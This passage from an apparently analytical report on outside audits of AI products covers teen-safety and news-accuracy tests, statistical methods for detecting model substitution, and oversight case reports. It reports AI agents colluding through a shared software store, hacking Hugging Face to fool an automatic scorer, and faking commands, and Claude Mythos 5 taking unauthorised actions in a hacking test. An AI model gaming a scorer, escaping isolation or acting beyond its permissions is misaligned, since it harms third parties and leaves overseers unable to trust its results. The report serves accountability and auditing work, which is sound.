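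OpenAI offered another explanation, saying that alerts can arrive only after accounts have been linked for about three hours and that much of the testing happened before then. This would also explain the pattern, since an account with weeks of sensitive conversations has usually been linked for weeks. New accounts that had been linked for longer than three hours could help distinguish the two explanations. Common Sense Media says it tested some and stands by its interpretation, but it does not say how many. A better test would be to link new accounts a week early, use half of them for ordinary homework and leave the others unused, then introduce the same crisis on all of them.

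Timing also weakens the test of age prediction, the system that is supposed to move teenagers who registered as adults into the teen version. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned middle school and gave their age as 13, but ChatGPT never moved the accounts. Fried reports that OpenAI allows up to two weeks for a prediction and applies weaker protections in the meantime. The test therefore shows that a child can go a week without the full protections, but not whether the system would eventually have recognised them.

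In another part of the dispute, Common Sense Media and OpenAI agree on the facts but judge them by different standards. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in the tutoring mode. Teenagers can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from their message. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Common Sense Media counts this as a failed parental control. OpenAI told Axios that it had designed the feature to be flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. As with the COMPAS scores, more testing cannot show which standard is right.

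Common Sense Media did not calculate how well its graders agreed. This matters little for whether an answer names a hotline, which anyone can check, but more for the finding that ChatGPT still talks like a friend, which takes judgement. The organisation tested only from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area and did not test voice conversations. It also takes money from the industry it rates. KRDO, a Colorado television station, reported that the Youth AI Safety Institute's backers include the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic. The organisation says it keeps full editorial control, and in this case it gave its lowest rating to a product from one of its funders.

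### Audits of news answers

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They graded more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

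They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. An answer could have both kinds of problem.

Results also varied widely between products. Gemini's answers had a significant problem 76% of the time, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, which is lower than the overall average.

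The figures are failure rates on test prompts that asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's reporting where possible. This made the grading more reliable, because journalists could compare an answer with their own organisation's coverage, but most people don't phrase their questions that way. The graders also had a stake in the result, since they worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were summarising.

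The BBC had published a smaller study of its own in February 2025, in which 51% of answers to 100 questions had significant problems. Its results in the later study were somewhat better, but the improvement is hard to attribute to the products alone because the news and many of the questions had changed.

A chatbot can also pass a fact check and still mislead. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, August 2026) described three studies in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could support conspiracy theories. The chatbots were vulnerable to gradual or sympathetic questioning. An audit that asks each question once, in neutral words, would tend to miss this weakness.

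### Counting what a system has already published

Testers can avoid unrepresentative prompts if a system publishes its answers to real users. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, for example, answered users' image requests in public posts. Around the start of 2026, many users asked it to undress people in photographs, and it posted sexualised images of women and children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated how many such images Grok posted over 11 days, from December 29 to January 8. Of about 4.6 million images, it examined a random sample of 20,000 and classed about 65% as sexualised, a category that included people in underwear or swimwear. It then scaled up:

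4.6 million × 0.65 ≈ 3 million images

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. This suggests about 23,000 such images in the full set, since each sampled image represents 230.

The sample is so large that sampling error hardly affects the figure of 3 million, though it could move the estimate for children up or down by about a fifth. Classification errors are a greater concern, especially for images of children, which made up only 0.5% of the sample. A program that wrongly flagged 0.5% of all other images would roughly double the count. People therefore have to check the flagged images, though they can only judge how old someone looks.

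AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined about 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December. It found that, of the images that contained people, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing and about 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. These percentages can't be compared directly with the other group's because AI Forensics left out images without people, and its 2% includes 18-year-olds and young people in any clothing.

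Of the four designs, this one comes closest to measuring what happened to real users, because nobody had to guess what they would ask. But a refused request produces no image, so the counts do not show how often Grok refused. They also leave out images that people made privately. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the requests behind the images, so its total combines altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist.

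### How updates date a finding

Each of these results describes a product during a particular period. On January 9, the day after the 11-day count ended, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in public replies, so the daily rate from that count may not hold for later days. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the Center for Countering Digital Hate had criticised ChatGPT for lacking effective ones. GAO tested in the spring, but the public learned the results in November, after all four companies said they had made changes.

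Careful testing makes the delay longer. Torney writes that a full assessment with test accounts and human reviewers can take weeks, while the models change continuously. Automated tests are faster but more likely to bypass the real product.

Repeating the same prompts after an update can show whether the answers have changed, but it is harder to show why. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so the new teen settings might not be responsible for the drop in hotline referrals. Testers could separate the two explanations by running teen and adult accounts side by side in both periods. If a model change for all users caused the drop, referrals should also fall on the adult accounts.

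Test results also depend on when each feature goes live. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but did not switch them on until September 10. A test of the alerts in late August would have failed however well the finished feature worked, and parents who had read the announcement might have believed it was already protecting their child.

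## Field tests of whether a service runs the model it names

OpenAI announced its new settings for teenagers, so testers knew when to repeat their work. But a company can compress, update or replace the model behind a service without telling anyone, so outside testers don't know that their earlier results are out of date. If the service never ran the model it names, a practice researchers call model substitution, the testers attributed their results to the wrong model.

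Some published research has probably relied on services that did not run the model they named. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 187 research papers whose authors had used them. Most of those authors worked in places such as China, where the developers restrict access. The study also compared three of the resellers with the official services. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through the resellers. When harmful requests were disguised in one common way, its answers also had a lower average harmfulness score through the resellers (about 0.68 against 0.90). A safety researcher who used one of these resellers would have reported that Gemini was harder to misuse than it was.

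Users see only the text a service returns, and a difference from the named model's output doesn't always mean fraud. Companies that host open-weight models compete on price, and many save memory through quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. They may also add a watermark to the text or change their software, and some may unknowingly run a faulty compressed copy that somebody else published.

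### Comparing two samples of text

An auditor who can download the named model can run a reference copy and compare many of its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage, ten times to both the service and the reference copy. They then counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agreed, and computed

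distance = (average agreement within the reference sample) + (average agreement within the service sample) − 2 × (average agreement between the samples)

If two answers agree at 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same sample or different ones, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the reference's answers still agree with one another at 12 positions, but the service's agree with one another at 16 and with the reference's at only 11, the distance is 12 + 16 − 22 = 6. The auditor repeatedly compares two samples from the reference copy to learn how large a distance chance alone produces.

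At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It nearly always detected when one model had been replaced by another, except when the two were closely related, such as two versions of Llama, where its power was about 75%.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one model offered by one company) at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven failed, and less than one of those failures would be expected by chance, because the researchers had set the test so that at most 1% of faithful endpoints should fail. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. An audit cost less than a dollar per set of prompts. Liang, one of the researchers, had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The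 researchers disclosed this and stated that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Honest services also differ

The 1% figure holds only if a faithful service uses the same settings as the reference copy. Providers choose their own temperature (the randomness of word choice), and many apply penalties for repeating words or add a system prompt. These choices change the text even when the weights are the same.

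In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models they knew were genuine. Model equality testing wrongly rejected these models 67% of the time, and another text test did so 53% of the time. In *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), model equality testing wrongly rejected genuine models in 29 of 30 trials with varied prompts and settings. Both teams were promoting rival tests, but the result is plausible because Gao and colleagues designed model equality testing for matching settings.

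AgentProv avoids much of the problem by ignoring the text. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three email programs, and records which one the model picks. System prompts rarely changed that choice, and the test wrongly rejected genuine models 7% of the time.

A very sensitive test may reject nearly every service, even honest ones. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked services for random numbers and strings, because models differ in which outputs they produce most often when asked for random ones. They compared companies offering the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and software. It is therefore more useful to test whether a service differs more than honest services do.

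### API-TAIL: counting the odd answers

In October 2026, the company TokenRhythm Technologies published *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the case where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The paper starts from the idea that a change of settings shifts all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that are very unlikely under the named model.

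The auditor collects about 200 answers, one per prompt, and feeds each through a local copy of the named model. At every position *t*, the copy gives a probability *q* to the word that the service used. (Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The surprisal of the word is

*s*ₜ = −log *q*

so an unlikely word has a high surprisal. The copy also gives the average surprisal to expect at that position, *H*ₜ, and its variance, σₜ². The score of the whole answer is

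*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the answer is more surprising than the model's own answers would be.

As an illustration, suppose an answer has 30 words, and at each position the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A typical answer then contains three of the unlikely words. With natural logarithms, the surprisals are 0.105 and 2.303, each *H*ₜ is 0.325 and each σₜ² is 0.434. An answer with three unlikely words scores 0, and one with eight scores

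*z* = (8 − 3) × 2.197 / √(30 × 0.434) ≈ 3.04

The genuine model would write an answer that odd about 0.8% of the time, or once or twice in 200 answers.

Now suppose an honest provider uses a higher temperature, at which the unlikely word comes up 20% of the time. About 48 of its 200 answers would contain eight or more unlikely words and score above 3. To prevent this, API-TAIL recomputes all the scores at every temperature *T* from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the one at which they balance out:

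*T̂* = the value of *T* that makes |Σ*z*ᵣ(*T*)| smallest, where *r* runs over the answers

In the example, this is about 1.58. At that temperature the model itself gives the unlikely word a probability of 0.2, so an answer needs 13 unlikely words to score above 3. Fewer than one honest answer in 200 has that many. The auditor then counts the odd answers that remain:

*K* = number of answers with *z*ᵣ(*T̂*) > 3

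One fitted temperature can't absorb every honest difference. The auditor therefore runs the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and levels of quantisation. For each one, they simulate 2,000 honest audits and find the count that 95% of those audits do not exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts:

τ = max over configurations *c* of the 95th percentile of *K* under *c*

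The service fails if *K*, the number of answers that score above 3, is greater than τ, which was between 5 and 8 in the experiments. Suppose τ is 7 and the service sends 20 of 200 requests to a substitute model. If half of the substitute's answers score above 3, *K* is at least 10 and the service fails. If only a quarter do, *K* is about 5 plus one or two answers from the named model, and the service probably passes.

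Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 endpoints that offered one of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. They used short answers with fixed settings and longer ones with each provider's default settings. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They measured the test's power by mixing real answers from cheaper models into the genuine model's answers. The table shows how often the test detected a substitute that produced 10% of 200 answers.

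| Named model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
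| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. All three exceptions involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the named model. When its developer served it and the answers were long, the test never detected the substitution, and power stayed at or below 7% even with 400 requests or when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. The same model from another provider was much easier to detect, so how a company serves a substitute can matter as much as which model it is.

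When Mei and colleagues set model equality testing to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, it had no power to detect 10% substitution on short answers. Each API-TAIL audit costs under $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The threshold is only as reliable as the list of configurations used to set it. If the list had omitted repetition penalties, the test would have wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. One provider that openly adds its own system prompt still failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The false-alarm rates also assume that the 26 endpoints ran the models they named. The researchers judged this from the providers' documentation and a brief check of whether each endpoint applied the temperature setting, which can't rule out occasional substitution.

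### Resellers and relays

Most resellers' customers want closed models, which auditors can't run locally. An auditor can instead use the developer's official API as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used LLMmap, a program that compares a service's answers to a set of questions with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 (46%) resembled a different model from the one on their label. At two resellers, the endpoints labelled GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

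Cost-cutting doesn't explain all 11 mismatches. In four of them, the answers resembled a larger or newer model than the one the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A correct match also doesn't guarantee equally good answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched correctly at all three resellers, although its medical score had fallen by more than half.

LLMmap's error rate is also in dispute. It wrongly flagged genuine models 3% of the time on six endpoints that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built, but 5 of 16 in tests by Fang and colleagues. At the second rate, 24 endpoints running the models they name would produce seven or eight mismatches, so the share of real substitutions could be well below 46%.

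Fang and colleagues built their own test from questions about obscure numerical facts. They looked for questions that the official model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and that other models answer differently. The test detected all 155 substitutions they tried and flagged none of the 16 genuine models. They then tested 28 endpoints on six relay platforms, which pass customers' requests on to a model and return the answers. Seven failed, and six of those offered Claude models. Answers from one platform's Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official answers 48% of the time, while the official model's answers differed from its own earlier ones 4% of the time.

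*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The researchers asked 25 questions per model, five times each, choosing questions that the official model usually got right and cheaper models usually missed. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price had significantly different accuracy on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The link with price is therefore only suggestive, especially since the relays were not a random sample.

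The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two only the second. At one relay, GPT-6 Astra went from slightly better than the official service to 25 points worse. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This would be consistent with the relay sending some requests to an older model.

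Instructions that a relay adds can also lower accuracy. In a pilot, Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about when to refuse, and Claude Opus's score rose from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40. They therefore do not claim to know which model any relay ran. Passing their test is also weak evidence that a relay runs the model it names. In simulations, the test flagged a relay only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, supplied a quarter of the answers presented as Astra's.

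Billing records gave stronger evidence of a discrepancy, but they didn't show its cause. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported more than 4,400. The relays may have added a long hidden system prompt or miscounted. The researchers could check their account balance at one relay, and it showed that they had paid for the extra tokens.

### What defeats tests of text

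All these tests fail if the substitute behaves like the named model on the auditor's questions. The substitute may be a closely related model, or it may answer so few requests that the difference looks like random variation. A provider that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model. Keeping the questions secret only delays this, according to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), because the provider sees each question when it arrives. A provider could also fine-tune a weak model to imitate a stronger one on known tests. New questions that look like ordinary requests make both tactics harder.

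A service can also run the model it names most of the time but deviate occasionally, for instance because some of its machines run a more compressed copy. *Ventor-QTest* measured both the average deviation and the deviation in the worst runs at seven services that hosted DeepSeek models. Neither was closely related to scores on a test of difficult science questions. But services whose worst runs deviated severely did worse on long computer tasks, where one bad stretch can make the whole task fail.

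### Proof from the provider

A provider that wants to be trusted can supply cryptographic evidence that it runs the model it names, but proving every answer would be far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one output of an image classifier much smaller than a language model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by proving only a random sample of answers.

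The provider first publishes a digest that commits it to one set of weights. For each answer, it records the scores it used to choose each word and sends the user a digest of that record. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for proof only after receiving the answer, when the provider can no longer change the record. The provider then reruns the committed model at full precision along the same sequence of words and proves how far the recorded scores are from the new ones, without revealing the weights.

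Rounding errors often cause small differences, but large ones are rare. For Llama 3 70B, the difference exceeded a set limit at 0.017% of words when the provider was honest, 1.7% when it used a more compressed copy, and 11% when it substituted the 8B version. At a strict threshold, the test flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of individual answers from compressed models and at least 42% of those from substitutes.

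Low detection rates like these are enough to catch a provider if the auditor checks many answers. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags only 1% of the bad answers. Each audited answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flagged. By the rule of three, 3,000 audited answers give about a 95% chance of at least one flag.

Guo and colleagues would tolerate up to three flags a day to protect honest providers. This lowers the daily chance of catching the cheat to about 35%, but a provider that kept cheating for a month would almost certainly be caught. They extrapolated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 answers from a few thousand honest ones. Keeping the records slowed the service by 1% or less. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, which is practical only because so few requests need one.

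The scheme works for closed models and can also expose false token counts, which may leave no trace in the text. However, the provider has to take part, and it must not recognise the auditor before it answers. The digest commits the provider to a set of weights, but someone with inside access still has to confirm that those are the weights safety testers examined.

### Closed models and changes over time

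API-TAIL can't check GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because only their developers can score answers with the models' weights. Comparing a relay with the official API can expose an unfaithful relay, but it can't show that the developer has changed the official model. To detect such a change without the developer's cooperation, outsiders can only compare the service's current behavior with its past behavior.

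Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, do this by comparing samples of text from different dates, using a standard statistical test of whether they come from the same source. They suggest that developers who build on these services could share the cost through community observatories. Chauvin and colleagues' cheaper test, based on the letter "x", made it affordable to check 189 endpoints at ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. The rate was about 2.2 changes per endpoint a year at Fireworks, a hosting company, compared with 0.8 at Chutes. The test needs word probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, return them. For the rest, an auditor can use the later test with tied words. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable inputs for that test on most of the endpoints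 they tried.

These tests can show that a service has changed, but not what changed. New hardware can trigger one as easily as a new model, and a service that has run a substitute model since its first day will pass. A safety tester can still record a baseline on the day of the safety test and later check whether the service behaves the same way. If it doesn't, the safety test needs repeating.

Like the safety test itself, the check has to run on the product that people use. In 2025, an altered system prompt affected Grok's answers to users on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third. An hourly check of Grok's developer API would have missed any change that affected only the version on X.

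## Case reports: the terms of outside audits and what follows a finding

Outside tests can show that a service gives dangerous answers or has changed since last month. To find out why, outsiders usually need access to the company's records and staff, and the company then sets the terms for what the auditors may ask, see and publish. In most cases, only the company can act on the findings.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

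In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software.) OpenAI found out a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their findings four weeks later in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

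The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Agents given one of these looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal software store. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

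The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Six resembled questions the investigators had previously proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the exercises had contributed. The impossible tasks suggest that they had, but the question also shifts attention from the model to the test.

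The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took requests from each other. The investigators could not follow this up, although it may have been the most useful lead for anyone deciding what to change in training.

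OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. These could show how the attack worked, but not how many agents took no part in it. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all, and added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, so a two-day inquiry would have given the public a much poorer account.

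The investigators could not query the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they could not test an explanation by, for example, giving the same model only solvable tasks. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to read most of them. It had run about 5% of the agents. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands or results that the agents had faked. All the fakes found were small, obvious experiments,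 but the investigators might have missed more convincing ones.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. One marked removal concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. According to the investigators, no unmarked removal was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth.

Only OpenAI had to act on the findings. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers its response and the security lessons it drew, but the outside investigators did not see it before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. Goyal and colleagues describe their investigation as the only external one.

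### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its models since at least October 2025, when METR received both the full and redacted drafts of one assessment (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For a review published on October 20, 2026, METR worked only from the internal version of a risk report that Anthropic had released in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight.

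Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Those limits offer less protection as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

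Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. Readers still can't check all of METR's reasoning, because some of it relied on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public risk report. These examples, whose details are not public, led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

By then Anthropic had begun giving another METR team access similar to an employee's, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of this work in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that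 Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on that information.

Anthropic's public report said that AI was accelerating its research, but not yet by a factor of 2, a statement that would also have been true of a factor of 1.2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

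Redaction removed most of the best evidence from the assessment with deep access but nothing from the lightweight review. Deeper access can therefore produce a better-informed conclusion that outsiders are less able to check.

An audit can also be useful before the auditor reaches a conclusion. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models entered real companies' systems during hacking tests. While assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

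A government tester can publish its findings before the developer responds. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test. The institute had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as it normally did at the time, but has since ended that practice. Anthropic, the developer, published its detailed reply, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 11 weeks later.

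### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who work inside a company depend on staff who are willing to talk. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites an October 1 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that members of the group had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

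OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not give details.

The three deny mishandling information. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to their open letter, Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

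These accounts are partly compatible, because a company can assign someone to talk to an auditor and still restrict what that person may disclose. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke any such rules without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were permitted to share.

The letter also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this effect, but it could occur even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know what they may discuss have a reason to tell an auditor less than they are allowed to. A company could reduce the problem by giving its staff and the auditor the same written list of permitted subjects before an audit starts.

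### Gender Shades and the effect of publicity

Auditors who need nothing from a company can publish without its agreement. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used black-box access and pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified at most 1% of lighter-skinned men, but all three made many errors on darker-skinned women.

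The study named the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not covered. They reported these error rates for darker-skinned women in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| Company | First test, 2017 | Second test, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
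| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved, and by August 2018 each did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This suggests that publicity worked but does not prove it. There are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved at the same pace from a worse start. The second test also reused the first test's photographs, so a company could have tuned its program to similar pictures without improving it as much for other people.

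Several conditions favoured the auditors. The fault was easy to state as a percentage, the companies knew how to reduce it, and fixing it also improved their product. Publicity may have less effect when the repair makes a product less attractive or the company rejects the standard. Amazon disputed the follow-up's methods. OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's tests of its teen accounts, partly because the two disagreed about what the product should do.

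A correct repair can also leave the main objection in place. Some critics of face analysis did not want police to use it at all, so equal error rates would not satisfy them.

### Duties to admit auditors and report incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, mainly requires disclosure and does not require companies to give outside evaluators access. Developers of the most powerful models must, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which these evaluators were involved.

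SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Goyal and colleagues explain that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger this duty, because the definition covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A developer can therefore leave a large break-in at another company unreported if nobody is hurt.

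The same law protects safety staff from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, so an employee who takes the same concern to an outside auditor must rely on the company's permission or on other laws.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an API or other means, including access to source code. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these providers. Separate rules determine when a company that modifies a model takes on such duties.

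A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They must send the Commission's AI Office an initial report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

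The Hugging Face breach shows two possible gaps in these European rules. The five-day deadline starts when the company learns of the breach, so it does not help during a week in which the company is unaware of it. The Act's duties centre on models that a company places on the EU market, but most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It would not set binding federal safety standards or override stronger state laws. It had not become law by December 4, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Anthropic's leaked draft was a variation on this bill that would have overridden a significant amount of state law,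 according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

### Testing without an invitation

Most field testers don't ask for permission, and many break a company's terms of service, for example by giving a false age, using an automated script or trying to get round a safeguard. The company can close their accounts, which ends the test, or sue them for breach of contract, or do both. GAO's investigators encountered account suspensions, among other defences.

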